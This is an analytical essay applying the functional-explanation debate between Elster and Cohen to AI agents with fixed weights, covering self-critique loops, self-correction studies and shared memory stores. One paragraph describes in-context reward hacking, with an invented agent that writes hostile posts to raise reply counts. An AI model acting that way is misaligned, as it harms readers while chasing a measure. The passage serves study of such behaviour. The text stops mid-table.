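# In-context adaptation and shared memory as feedback within a single run

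## What a functional explanation claims and why it needs a feedback loop

A functional explanation accounts for a social practice by pointing to something the practice does, usually a benefit it brings to a group. Social scientists have explained religion, punishment and the state this way. *Functional explanation and evolutionary social science*, a survey of the controversy, cites Émile Durkheim's claim that the division of labour exists to promote social solidarity, and Marx's view that the state serves the interests of the ruling class. Critics find such explanations mysterious because the benefit comes after the practice and people need not have intended it. The usual response is to identify a feedback loop. If a practice produces a benefit that helps keep the practice going, then the benefit helps explain why the practice persists.

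The same problem now arises for software. When several AI agents work on one task, they may coordinate in regular ways that nobody wrote into their instructions. The underlying models do not change during the work, but the agents write, reread and revise notes, which changes the text they work from. Whether such changes can complete a feedback loop depends on what the loop has to do, which philosophers of social science debated at length in the 1970s and 1980s.

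### The form of the explanation

A functional explanation claims that practice X exists, or persists, in group Z because of its effect Y. The Hopi rain ceremonies, which Merton discussed in *Manifest and Latent Functions* (1957), have become a standard example. Merton proposed looking at what the ceremonies do for the people who hold them, because an observer who considers only their failure to produce rain will attribute their survival to superstition or inertia. The ceremonies periodically bring scattered members of the group together for a common activity, which reinforces the group's identity. Merton called this a latent function, meaning a consequence that helps a group adjust or adapt and that its members neither intend nor recognise. (Where they do intend it, the function is manifest.) In this example, X is the ceremony, Y is the reinforcement of group identity and Z is the Hopi.

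This shows only that the ceremony has a good effect. The claim that the ceremony persists because of that effect needs separate evidence. G. A. Cohen, a philosopher who defended functional explanation, wrote in an essay in John Roemer's collection *Analytical Marxism* (1986) that Merton had blurred the two claims. One of Merton's examples was the Hawthorne research at Western Electric, where investigators varied the lighting for an experimental group and found that output rose both in that group and in a control group whose lighting they had not changed. They later studied how the experiment itself affected relations among the workers. Cohen commented that this effect may well be a function of the experiment, but it cannot help to explain why the experiment took place.

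He made the same point with an invented case. Ten communities without a religion are all close to collapse. A prophet visits each one, and one community adopts his religion because its members like his looks. The other nine perish. The surviving community needed a religion, and the religion saved it, but that need does not explain why it has one.

In *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9 Functional Explanation* (Williams and fellow students, 2004), a set of seminar questions with the instructor's replies, one student brought up a finding that children who eat breakfast do better at school, and worried that social class might explain it. The instructor answered that even if the finding were sound, it would not be a functional explanation, because it only reports an effect of breakfast. A functional explanation would use that effect to explain why children eat breakfast, and would need some path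 by which doing well at school leads children to eat breakfast.

### Elster's five conditions and the missing mechanism

Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist and the best-known critic of functional explanation in Marxism, built this requirement into a definition. In *Explaining Technical Change* (1983) he held that the function Y of a practice X for a group Z explains the practice when five conditions hold, and only then:

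1. Y is an effect of X.
2. Y is beneficial for Z.
3. The actors who produce X do not intend Y.
4. The actors in Z do not recognise Y, or at least do not recognise that X causes it.
5. Y maintains X by a causal feedback loop that passes through Z.

The conditions on intention and recognition distinguish functional explanation from explanation by purpose. If Hopi elders held the ceremony to keep their people together, that purpose would explain it, and the solidarity that actually followed would not be needed to explain it. The feedback condition addresses how an effect can explain behaviour that seems to come before it. Elster noted in his essay in Roemer's collection that a single event cannot be caused by what came after it, so the thing to be explained has to be a recurrent pattern. Behaviour at one time can then have consequences that maintain similar behaviour later.

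Elster's main criticism of existing functional explanations concerns this last condition. Their proponents typically show only that a practice has an effect and that the effect benefits someone. But the benefit can be an accident. Even a genuine, regular benefit doesn't explain the practice if a third factor produces both the practice and its usefulness. Elster took an example of this from the historian Paul Veyne. Subjects in classical antiquity resigned themselves to their rulers, which was useful to the rulers. On Veyne's account, this resignation came from a spontaneous psychological tendency to make peace with a situation one cannot change. Severe inequality both triggered that tendency and made resignation useful. An observer would find resignation wherever it served the rulers, but would be wrong to conclude that it existed because it served them.

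Biologists don't have to trace the feedback loop for every trait, because the theory of natural selection explains in general how an organ's usefulness leads to its spread. Elster did not think this justification carried over to social science. Institutions adapt slowly and their surroundings change fast, so a society seldom comes near the equilibrium at which its practices would fit its needs. He did accept the analogy for competition between firms, in a passage that Williams quotes. Reinforcement, in which reward makes a behaviour more frequent, is another candidate for the loop. Outside such cases, Elster wanted explanations to trace the loop through the actions of individual people.

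### Cohen's reply and Elster's answer

Cohen argued that a functional explanation can be justified before anyone knows the mechanism behind it. His example was an industry in which large factories replace small workshops and produce more cheaply. If scale grows only when growth would bring savings, and always grows then, it is reasonable to hold that scale grows because growth brings savings, even if nobody can yet say whether far-sighted managers or blind competition caused the growth. People accept ordinary causal explanations in the same way. Someone who has never heard of oxygen can have overwhelming evidence that a match lit because somebody struck it. Likewise, someone who knows no genetics but sees one insect species after another develop resistance to a new pesticide will rightly conclude that the insects develop it because it protects them.

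The evidence in such cases supports what Cohen called a consequence law. With A for the practice and B for its benefit, the law has the form

if (if A, then B), then A.

In words, the practice occurs whenever it would bring the benefit. The inner conditional, that the practice would bring the benefit, states a disposition that the situation has before the practice begins. Cohen explained the practice by this disposition, and so avoided explaining an earlier event by a later one.

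Cohen said that identifying the mechanism "elaborates" the explanation, and he described several forms the elaboration might take. In a purposive elaboration, the managers see that larger plants are cheaper and build them for that reason. In a Darwinian elaboration, some firms grow for reasons unconnected with cost, such as prestige, and competition removes the firms that stayed small. The savings then explain why the average plant in the industry became larger, even though no single firm grew because of them. In a Lamarckian elaboration, use itself reshapes the thing being used, without foresight or competition, as if teeth grew sharper from chewing food that requires sharp teeth. Cohen added self-deception as a special case of purpose, in which people respond to the benefit without fully admitting it to themselves.

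Elster conceded that his earlier writings had not done justice to the proposal and that it was "hard to fault" in principle. His remaining objections were practical. A law needs many instances, but the historical cases that interested Cohen have very few; the rise of capitalism seems to be the only instance of the law that is supposed to explain it. Elster also thought that researchers would do better to look for a mechanism than to collect more confirmations. He found "beneficial" too vague a term for a law and "optimal" too hard to check. In the Veyne case, he pointed out, resignation occurs whenever it would be useful to the rulers. This fits Cohen's formula perfectly, but the usefulness still does not explain the resignation.

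Elster then worked through a loop with five links to show how an explanation improves as an observer learns more of them. Upward social mobility makes a regime more prosperous, because able people move into the ruling class. Prosperity makes the regime legitimate to its subjects and also creates openings. Legitimacy leads people to hope for individual advancement rather than revolt. The desire to advance and the openings together produce more mobility. An observer who knows only that mobility occurs whenever it would raise prosperity has a functional explanation. One who also knows that prosperity brings legitimacy and openings has a better explanation, though still a functional one. Adding the remaining links turns it into an ordinary causal account of a loop. Elster concluded that a functional explanation is second-best, because it is a causal explanation with some of the links missing.

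Elster and Cohen ended up closer than the tone of their dispute suggests. By 1986 Elster thought it "excessively purist" in principle to demand that an explainer show the whole loop, but he kept that demand as the only workable policy for research. He still assumed that a loop exists. Cohen did not accept even that, because a disposition can operate before the practice has had any effect. For example, a planner who foresees the savings from a large factory will build it before there are any savings. Elster would call that an intentional explanation. Schwartz (online 2022) argued in *Functional Explanation and Metaphysical Individualism* that Elster's emphasis on mechanisms supports functional explanation better than Cohen's laws do, and Philip Pettit has defended functional explanation as an account of why a practice would survive disturbances.

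It makes sense to start with the stricter standard for practices among AI agents. A consequence law about these practices could be true for Veyne's reason, that some constant feature of the agents produces both the practice and the conditions in which it is useful. The path is also much easier to inspect than anything in the history of capitalism, because most of it is text that an experimenter can save.

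### Weights, context and runs

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, a small piece at a time. Its output depends on its weights and its context. The weights are numerical parameters set during training, and they stay fixed in the cases discussed here. The context is the text the model can draw on when it produces its next output. It may include instructions, the model's own earlier outputs, file contents and command results. An agent is a language model together with software that carries out the actions the model writes, such as opening a file or running a test, and adds the results to the context.

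An attempt is one try at a task. An attempt to repair a fault, for example, ends when the tests pass or fail. A run is the period over which a system's context and memory carry forward without a reset, and it may contain many attempts. When there are several agents, we have to specify whose run we mean. If a programmer restarts one agent with an empty context but leaves the team's notes in place, that agent's run has ended while the group's run continues. The notes are an example of shared memory, which is any record that several agents can read and write.

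A model with weights w and context c produces output x with probability p(x | c, w). Since w is fixed, the same context always gives the same probabilities. If an agent behaves differently late in a run than it did early on, the difference comes from chance or from a change in the context.

### Four agents and a notes file

Suppose four agents edit the files of one program and keep a shared notes file. Without coordination, two agents can open the same file, and the second to save, still working from the old version, overwrites the first agent's edit. The practice to be explained is that an agent posts a claim in the notes before it edits a file, and the others see the claim and work on other files. The effect is that fewer edits are overwritten.

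Real systems use similar practices. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to a coding tool from the AI company Anthropic, warns that two sessions editing the same copy of a project can overwrite each other. Its remedies include a single writer, separate working copies, and a rule that each session owns its own files. An engineering post from Anthropic describes several Claude agents working in parallel, each of which takes a "lock" on a task by writing a text file into a common directory, as the surrounding software prescribes. *AgentRoom* (2026) describes a shared workspace in which the software assigns a file to the agent that claims it and rejects a second claim, so ownership does not depend on how the agents read one another's messages. The agents in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) add comments giving the author and purpose of each block of code,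 and leave each other's comments in place unless a task requires a change. The system includes this convention in every agent's standing instructions.

In these four cases, the rule exists because a person foresaw a benefit and wrote the rule down or built it into the software. Cohen could call this a purposive elaboration and Elster an intentional explanation, but neither would need the benefit to feed back and sustain the rule. The instructions in the running example therefore mention the notes file but include no rule about claims. Early in the run one agent happens to post a claim, others do the same, and hours later all four are still doing it. The question is why they continue.

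Claims on files can reduce overwriting only where agents would otherwise have worked on the same file, and that may be uncommon. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) examined 577,045 pairs of coding work in progress at the same time and found that 7.38% had any edited file in common. Of the overlapping pairs, 65.0% shared exactly one file, and about a third shared only documentation, configuration and similar files. Among 6,945 pairs with nearly identical titles, 79.6% had no file in common, so a claim on a file would not have prevented the duplicated work. Four agents in one small code base may well edit the same file more often than these figures suggest. Whether claims reduce overwriting there has to be measured, and the fact that the agents' weights are fixed has no bearing on it.

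They also don't settle whether the effect is a benefit. "Beneficial for Z" can mean here that the team gets further with its assigned task, which doesn't require agents to have welfare. The practice prevents some edits from being lost, but agents spend time posting and reading claims, and files lie idle when an agent claims them and never releases them. Elster's complaint that "beneficial" is vague is much less of a problem here, because an experimenter can count lost edits and finished tasks.

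An agent can recognise the benefit even if its weights are fixed. A model's training text probably includes plenty of discussion of file locks and why programmers use them, so an agent may write alongside its very first claim that the claim will prevent conflicts. Or an agent may record the connection halfway through the run, by adding to the notes that no edit has gone missing since the claims began. The conditions on intention and recognition can therefore fail at the outset, or hold for a while and then fail, without any change in the weights.

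Fixed weights matter for the feedback condition because they prevent training from strengthening whatever behaviour led to good results. Feedback can still occur through the context. For that, the reduction in lost edits has to change something that an agent later reads, and the changed text has to make a new claim more likely than it would otherwise have been. In one turn of the loop, an agent would post a claim, its edit would survive, a record would show that it survived, and an agent would read the record and post another claim.

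Two other explanations of the same behaviour don't depend on its benefit. The weights might make the model post a claim whenever it has a shared notes file in its context, as readily in the tenth hour as in the first. If the same weights also make it prefer small edits that seldom collide, the team will post frequent claims and lose few edits, but the low number of lost edits won't be what sustains the claims. This is Veyne's third factor again. Alternatively, the agents could be copying old claims in the notes. Claims would then lead to more claims in a loop, but the loop would continue even if no claim had ever saved an edit.

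The benefit in this example is also hard to notice, because it is the absence of lost edits. A lost edit leaves traces, such as a missing function or a test that used to pass and now fails, but an edit that survives looks like any other. Unless an agent notes that the losses have stopped, or the notes still describe earlier losses for comparison, the context may contain no sign of the benefit, and the benefit then can't make the next claim more likely.

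## Reflection within one agent's run

The simplest case of feedback through the context is a single agent that retries a task after failing it. If the agent writes down what went wrong and reads that note before trying again, the outcome of one attempt can change the next without changing the agent's weights. This case is easier to study than four agents sharing a notes file, because a test or a simulator can detect a failed attempt, but nothing detects when the notes have prevented an edit from being lost.

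Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, gave this procedure the form that most later work starts from. An "actor", which is a language model, attempts the task. An "evaluator" scores the attempt; it may be another model, a simple rule or a set of tests. A "self-reflection" model then reads the record of the attempt and the score and writes a short critique. The software adds the critique to a memory, which the actor has in its context at the next attempt. Write τ for the record of an attempt, r for its score, s for the critique and m for the memory. Attempt number t then leads to the next one as follows:

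r(t) = Evaluate(τ(t))
s(t) = Reflect(τ(t), r(t), m(t))
m(t+1) = m(t) with s(t) added

The actor produces the next attempt with probability p(τ(t+1) | task, m(t+1), w). Only m has changed, since w stands for the fixed weights.

### One turn of the loop

Shinn and colleagues give an example from AlfWorld, a set of simulated households that an agent explores by typing commands. The task was to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The agent searched the drawers, found a mug beside a lamp on desk 1, and picked it up. It then went to desk 2 and tried twice to use the lamp, which was still on desk 1. The simulator returned a message that nothing happened, and the attempt failed. The critique included the lamp's location and a plan to go there first. On the second attempt, the agent went to desk 1, took the mug, switched on the lamp and succeeded.

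The critique was only partly right. According to the critique, the agent failed because it looked for the mug before the lamp, but the actual mistake was using a lamp from across the room. The agent took the mug first again on the second attempt, and the order didn't matter. The useful part of the critique was probably the lamp's location.

Each pass through this loop can fail in several ways. The agent may get no reliable signal that it failed, or the critique may be wrong about the cause. The agent may also read a sound critique without changing its behavior, or the critique may drop out of the context before the agent needs it. Even when the second attempt succeeds, it might have succeeded without any critique, because the model's output varies by chance.

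### What the original experiments found

In AlfWorld, the critique was triggered when the agent had repeated an action and got the same response for more than three cycles, or had taken more than 30 actions. The agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 retries. A comparison agent that started again without a critique stopped improving between the sixth and seventh attempts. Shinn and colleagues reported a 22-percentage-point advantage for the agent that used critiques.

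They also used 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The evaluator compared each answer with the correct one. To test whether the critique mattered, they gave one agent only the record of its last attempt and gave another both the record and a critique. The second agent scored 8 points higher.

For programming, the agent wrote its own tests, so the feedback didn't depend on a known answer. GPT-4 solved 80.1% of the Python problems in the HumanEval collection on a single try, and 91.0% with Reflexion. On the MBPP collection, Reflexion lowered accuracy from 80.1% to 77.1%. The agent's tests probably caused the drop. Of the MBPP programs that passed them, 16.3% were wrong, compared with 1.4% for HumanEval, and an agent has no reason to revise a wrong program that passes its tests.

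An ablation, which removes parts of a system to see what each contributes, separated the signal from the critique on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust:

| Condition | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One try | 60% |
| Critique without tests | 52% |
| Tests without critique | 60% |
| Tests and critique | 68% |

Without tests, the agent couldn't tell whether its program already worked, so it kept editing and damaged correct code. When it had tests but no critique, it saw the errors but failed to fix them. Each eight-point gap is only four problems, so the sizes of the gaps are uncertain.

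Reflexion had clear failures too. Shinn and colleagues stopped a test on WebShop, a simulated online shop, after four attempts because the agent wasn't improving and its critiques weren't helpful. A weaker model, starchat-beta, solved 26% of HumanEval problems with or without Reflexion.

### Correction without an outside signal

The question-answering results depended on a grader that knew the answers. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested self-correction with and without such a grader. They had models answer questions, then review and revise their answers up to twice. In one condition the correct answer was used to decide when to stop, while in the other the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), CommonSenseQA (common sense) and HotPotQA. The table gives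 accuracy in percent.

| Model and condition | GSM8K | CommonSenseQA | HotPotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, first answer | 75.9 | 75.8 | 26.0 |
| GPT-3.5, stops when correct | 84.3 | 89.7 | 29.0 |
| GPT-3.5, no signal, two rounds | 74.7 | 41.8 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, first answer | 95.5 | 82.0 | 49.0 |
| GPT-4, stops when correct | 97.5 | 85.5 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4, no signal, two rounds | 89.0 | 80.0 | 43.0 |

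Without the rule that stopped revision once an answer was correct, the gains turned into losses. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 was more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one than to correct a wrong answer. The stopping rule had hidden this, because revision can't lower accuracy if the model never revises a correct answer. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

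This objection applies to Reflexion's results on HotPotQA, but not to the AlfWorld rule or the self-written tests, which needed no answer key. The Rust ablation supports the objection, since critique without tests did worse than a single try.

Results from 2026 no longer support the flat claim that models cannot correct their own answers. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models and found gains on every benchmark when they pooled the models. The clearest gains came on SAT, a logic puzzle in which each variable must be set to true or false so that a whole formula is true. A solution is hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview from 97% to 100%. Revision made a correct SAT answer wrong in at most 2.1% of cases, compared with up to 13.25% on harder reasoning and knowledge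 questions. A model that checks its SAT answer against the formula produces its own outcome signal, so these results fit the view that useful revision needs a signal, but they show that the signal doesn't always have to come from outside.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, found a less favourable picture across 29 models with publicly available weights. Always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 settings on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on causal reasoning. Zhang's accounting explains why strong models have less to gain. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, R the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and H the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

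change in accuracy = (1 − a)R − aH.

A model that starts at 95% needs R to be more than 19 times H just to break even. In one of Zhang's runs, Phi-4-reasoning-plus began with 1,220 right answers out of 1,319. Revision repaired 27 of the 99 wrong answers and spoiled 31 of the right ones. It repaired 27% and spoiled only 2.5%, and still lost ground. (Many of that model's chains of reasoning hit a length limit, so the figures describe reasoning that was cut short.)

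### Critique against plain retry

An agent that retries after reflecting gets another chance as well as a critique. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared Reflexion with an agent that retried without memory of earlier attempts. Both had six attempts and shared the same first one. The tasks came from WebShop and from MiniWoB, a collection of small computer-control exercises.

In both environments, Reflexion solved more tasks than plain retry with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4 nano, and fewer with GLM-4.7-FlashX. The largest gain was on WebShop, where Reflexion had originally failed. GPT-5.4 nano solved 39% of tasks there with plain retry and 55% with Reflexion, with a 95% interval for the gain of 8 to 25 points, while GLM-4.7-FlashX fell from 50% to 46%. Two newer methods of keeping written lessons also helped in some settings and hurt in others.

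Bai and colleagues then reran AlfWorld and HotPotQA with GPT-4o-mini. The agent wrote a critique after each failure, but the software sometimes withheld the stored critiques from the next attempt, to separate the effect of writing a critique from the effect of using it. On HotPotQA, the shared first attempt scored 36%. After five attempts, an agent that saw every critique scored 49%, and one that saw none scored 50%. Retrying without seeing the critiques therefore produced the whole improvement, whereas Shinn and colleagues had reported that their agents never solved a failed question by retrying without critiques.

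On AlfWorld, an agent that saw every critique was ahead after three attempts, with 76.1% of tasks solved, but then made no more progress. The agent without critiques ended at 74.6%, though it solved 13 tasks that the first agent missed and missed 15 that the first agent solved. Withholding critiques a quarter of the time gave the best result, 81.3%. Bai and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between applying the apparent lesson of a failure and exploring alternatives. An agent that always reads the same account of its failure may keep pursuing one wrong idea.

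A functional explanation requires the success rate to rise more than it would if the agent never saw the critiques, so a rising rate alone is weak evidence of feedback. Changed behaviour is not enough either. *Behavioral Controllability of Agentic Models for Information Extraction* (2026) reports that reflection by a language model substantially changed how an agent worked but only modestly improved its output.

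As of late 2026, the evidence indicates that models can correct themselves without outside help when they can check the answer, and that written critiques can beat plain retry, but neither finding holds for every model and task. Most of these experiments used small or older models, so they provide little evidence about the strongest current systems.

### Wrong, ineffective and lost critiques

In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) examined old Reflexion logs from AlfWorld, produced with GPT-3.5-turbo, and counted how many critiques nearly copied an earlier one. Of 50 tasks that needed at least one critique, 16 had a memory in which half or more of the later critiques were near-copies. None of the 121 critiques from those 16 tasks mentioned the task's object. In one task, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine. All 14 of its critiques were about a tomato and a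 microwave, although the simulator restated the correct task at the start of every attempt.

Dixit and colleagues then reran the 16 tasks, wiping the memory before each attempt. The agent solved two of them on the first try, after previously needing seven and eight attempts. It still failed to solve the other 14 in ten attempts, so the false critiques can't fully explain those failures.

These memories resemble the copied claims in the notes file. Each critique led to another like it while the agent kept failing. The fact that a lesson stays in an agent's memory is therefore no evidence that it helps. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, points out that such systems store a lesson based on the agent's own judgement, without checking that it is true.

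More specific feedback reduced the problem, but a critique that identified the task correctly was often not enough for the agent to solve it. Dixit and colleagues wrote a program that extracted the failed actions from the record and added them to the request for a critique. With this change, 86% of critiques mentioned the right object, but the agent still solved only three of the 16 tasks. GPT-4o-mini named the right object every time without this help and solved two.

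Reflexion also loses critiques, because it usually keeps only one to three of them to fit the limited context. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a recent version that holds at most three and drops the oldest first, whether or not it is useful. A larger memory doesn't solve this, since the agent still has to select what to read. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) cites work by Hu and colleagues in which old and new experiences compete for the limited context during retrieval.

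### How fixed weights can produce changed behaviour

Because the weights are fixed, a critique can affect the agent only through the context. Dherin, Munn and colleagues worked out how closely the effect of adding context resembles that of changing the weights in *Learning without training* (2025).

Most language models are transformers, which process text in small pieces called tokens. In each layer, an attention step collects information from the other tokens into a list of numbers, or vector, for the current token. A small neural network then processes the vector, beginning by multiplying it by a matrix of weights, W. Let a₀ be the vector that the attention step produces without the critique, and a₁ the vector it produces with the critique in context. The model computes Wa₁. It would get the same result from a₀ if the matrix were W + ΔW, where

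ΔW = W(a₁ − a₀)a₀ᵀ / ‖a₀‖².

Here a₀ᵀ is a₀ written as a row, and ‖a₀‖² is the sum of its squared entries. We can check the formula by multiplying the new matrix by a₀. Since a₀ᵀa₀ equals ‖a₀‖², the result is Wa₀ + W(a₁ − a₀), which is Wa₁.

Many matrices would do this, and ΔW is the one with the smallest sum of squared entries. It is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one, the simplest kind of change. It affects a vector only to the extent that the vector points along a₀, and has no effect on vectors at right angles to a₀.

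The simple formula covers one layer, assumes that a₀ is not zero, and leaves out the shortcuts that real transformers use to carry a layer's input past its main computation. Dherin and colleagues extend it to a stack of layers with shortcuts, where each layer also needs an added vector. They tested the extension on a ten-layer transformer trained on a simple prediction task, and the two computations agreed to about one part in a million. But ΔW depends on the token being processed, so each new token needs a different ΔW. The computer also never carries out the update, which is a second calculation that would have given the same output.

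The result is also limited evidence of learning, because the equivalence holds for any text and any weights, even those of an untrained model. A misleading critique or a string of nonsense also has a corresponding ΔW. Dherin and colleagues show that successive updates can be written as steps of gradient descent, the usual method of training, but they acknowledge that this follows from simple algebra. They obtain an exact match with training on a recognisable goal only for a simplified form of attention with specially chosen weights.

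Elster's feedback condition requires a causal path but doesn't say where that path must store its information. The condition is therefore unaffected by the objection that only a change in the weights counts as real learning, and that an agent which reads a note has merely been given different input. A hospital that changes a written checklist after an accident has responded to the accident, even if no nurse remembers it.

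A more careful version of the objection is that context only brings out abilities the model already learned in training. Dherin and colleagues review the evidence, which is mixed. One study they cite found that models did almost as well when the examples in their context had random labels, which suggests that the models learned little from the examples. Another found that larger models do pick up deliberately switched labels. But in the AlfWorld example, the agent found the lamp by looking, and it can't have learned the lamp's location from training on that room. Even if a critique only brought out an existing ability, the failed attempt would still help explain why the agent used that ability on the next attempt.

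How long the change lasts depends on where it is stored. If someone deletes the critique, the model goes back to its earlier probabilities. *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a way to make the improvement permanent. After a critique leads to a better answer, training adjusts the weights so that the model produces that answer without the critique.

### What sustains a practice and what comes along with it

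Reflexion writes a critique when an attempt fails and stops when one succeeds. This shows how an outcome can change behaviour, but in a maintaining feedback loop, a practice must also continue because of its good effect. Suppose a coding agent fails because it submitted a program without running the tests, and it writes a critique with a reminder to run them first. The next submission succeeds. If the agent moves on to similar tasks with the same memory, it may keep running the tests because the old critique is still there, even if no record of the success enters its context.

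Success could still help preserve the critique. Suppose the memory holds three critiques, and each failure adds a new one and pushes out the oldest. Running tests would prevent failures, so the critique recommending them would stay in memory longer and the agent would keep running tests for longer. Any other critique in memory would also stay longer, including a useless one about the order of function names. The agent might follow both pieces of advice for equally long, but only the advice about tests would persist because following it prevented failures.

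The same distinction applies to harmful effects. Researchers use the term in-context reward hacking for cases in which an agent, responding to feedback during use, increases a measured quantity and causes harm that the measure leaves out. In an invented example, an agent writes posts for a company and sees how many replies each one gets. Accusing posts get more replies, so the agent writes more of them, and readers become more hostile to one another. The agent's context includes the reply count but not the hostility, so the replies would explain why the accusing tone persists, while the hostility would be a by-product. If the hostility brought in more replies, it would be part of the loop, even though nobody had asked for it.

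In Zhang's experiments, revision raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K from 17.4% to 43.0%. It corrected 381 wrong answers but made 44 right ones wrong, which was 19.1% of those the model had originally got right. If a developer kept the revision step because of the higher score, the corrections would help explain why it stayed, and the new errors would be a by-product. Within the experiment, neither effect sustained the practice, because the procedure required the model to revise and would have done so even if every revision had made things worse.

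## Shared scratchpads and memory pools

A lesson in one agent's private memory can directly change only what that agent does next. If several agents share a store, one can write a lesson, another can act on it, and the result can affect whether the lesson stays in use. Elster's feedback condition requires the causal path to pass through the group, so a functional explanation of a team's practice needs roughly this kind of path.

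In the example of four agents and a notes file, one turn of the loop might start when agent A loses an edit because agent C had the same file open. A writes in the notes that agents should post a claim before they edit. An hour later agent B reads this entry and posts a claim, C sees the claim and works on another file, and B's edit survives. B adds a line under A's entry to report that the claim worked. Agent D reads both lines and posts a claim of its own. If B had lost its edit anyway, it might have corrected A's advice or deleted it.

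The path breaks if nobody opens the entry again, or if agents follow the advice without recording how it turned out.

### Loops through the group and loops side by side

A shared store doesn't guarantee a group loop. Suppose each of the four agents puts its name on its entries and reads only its own. All four may end up running the tests before they submit their work, because they have the same weights and run into similar failures. An observer would see a team-wide habit, but it would come from four separate loops. If someone removed three of the agents, the fourth would carry on as before. The habit might persist because it helps each agent with its own work, but its benefit to the team wouldn't affect whether it persists.

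A loop can also pass through the group without any shared store. If A's claim leads C to leave a file alone, and A records in its private notes that its edit survived, then A's next claim depends partly on what C did. Whether a loop passes through the group depends more on whether another agent's behaviour is a link in the path from the effect back to the practice than on where the record is kept.

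### Copied experience and copied errors

A stored entry has an effect only through what agents do after they retrieve it. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied this step with three agents, each with its own memory of past tasks. One agent wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about hospital records, one predicted the path of a self-driving car, and one classified attacks on networked devices. Each record paired a task with what the agent had done. For each new task, the software retrieved the records of the one to four most similar past tasks and put them in the context as examples. Most experiments used GPT-4o-mini.

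The more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the retrieved output, a tendency Xiong and colleagues call experience-following. The correlation alone is weak evidence of copying, since similar tasks often have similar right answers. A further experiment with the driving agent provides stronger evidence. The researchers retrieved the same old tasks but replaced the agent's outputs with the correct paths from the dataset. The agent did worse with its own outputs from the start, and when it stored everything it produced, the gap widened during the run because its earlier errors lowered its later performance.

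The next table gives the success rate in percent under four rules for adding records to memory. The fixed memory contained only the examples the agent started with.

| Rule for adding records | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing (fixed memory) | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Add everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Add what a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
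| Add what matches the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Adding everything to memory was worse than adding nothing in all three cases, though by very little for network attacks. The best rule for choosing what to add needed an answer key, which a working team usually doesn't have. A language model was a useful substitute for the answer key on the hospital questions, but with the driving agent it let in so many bad records that performance was worse than with the fixed memory.

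An error in such a memory can multiply. If an agent retrieves a wrong record and produces a similar wrong output, the software stores that output as another record, which an agent may retrieve in a later task. This feedback loop, like the loop of copied claims in the notes file, doesn't depend on any benefit. Xiong and colleagues tested agents one at a time, so they didn't observe errors passing between agents. But a retrieved example is text in the context regardless of who wrote it, so the same tendency probably carries over to shared stores.

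Deleting a wrong entry may not end its influence. Suppose the notes tell agents to claim a whole directory when they only need one file, and agents do this for several hours before someone deletes the advice. An agent that later summarises the records of their work will find many successful edits that followed a directory claim, and may write the same advice again. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this error reproduction, in which an agent derives a rule again from records of actions the rule shaped. They found associations between earlier and later rules in a single agent's memory, which they describe as consistent with this mechanism but not as proof of it.

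They also built a memory that keeps records of actions and outcomes but no rules. The agent can write guidance from these records for the current task, then discards it afterwards. With Llama-4-Scout in AlfWorld, the simulated households from the Reflexion experiments, this agent solved 54.7% of new tasks, compared with 41.6% for an agent that kept only records, 42.7% for one that kept only rules, and 33.3% for one that kept both. The new design also uses past outcomes to decide what kind of guidance to write, so the gain may not come entirely from discarding rules. With Gemma-4-31B on a set of simulated science tasks, keeping both records and rules averaged 56.3%, slightly higher than the 54.1% average from discarding the rules.

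A practice can therefore outlast the entry that recommends it. For example, the agents may go on claiming directories after the advice to do so is gone. An entry may also stay in the notes long after every agent has stopped following it.

### Why an entry stays

The simplest shared store is an append-only board, where agents can add messages but nothing removes them. Every entry therefore persists, and its persistence does not depend on its effect.

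An append-only board can still carry feedback. Agents can reply to an old message that its advice failed, or that it saved them an hour, and later readers may treat the message differently. Because every entry stays on the board, feedback shows up in which entries agents act on.

Other stores delete entries according to use. Xiong and colleagues tried removing any record that the agent had retrieved no more than a set number of times in a given period. When they combined this rule with the strict filter for new records, the memory for hospital questions shrank from 1,012 records to 302 and accuracy barely changed. The driving agent lost 711 of its 1,178 records with no change in its success rate, so most of what the two agents had stored was apparently redundant.

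Frequent retrieval is still poor evidence that a record helps. The software retrieves a record because its task resembles the current one, so a record survives as long as similar tasks keep arriving. A wrong answer to a common question could be retrieved many times before a right answer to a rare question is retrieved at all.

Xiong and colleagues also tested a rule based on outcomes. Let f be the number of times the agent has retrieved a record, and let u₁, …, u_f be scores for the tasks in which the record served as an example. Once f is greater than a minimum n, the software deletes the record if

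(u₁ + … + u_f) / f ≤ β,

where β is a threshold that the designer sets. The minimum prevents one unlucky task from condemning a record. The table shows success rates in percent with each deletion rule. In each row, the same judge that approved new records also supplied any scores for deletion.

| Judge and deletion rule | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, no deletion | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
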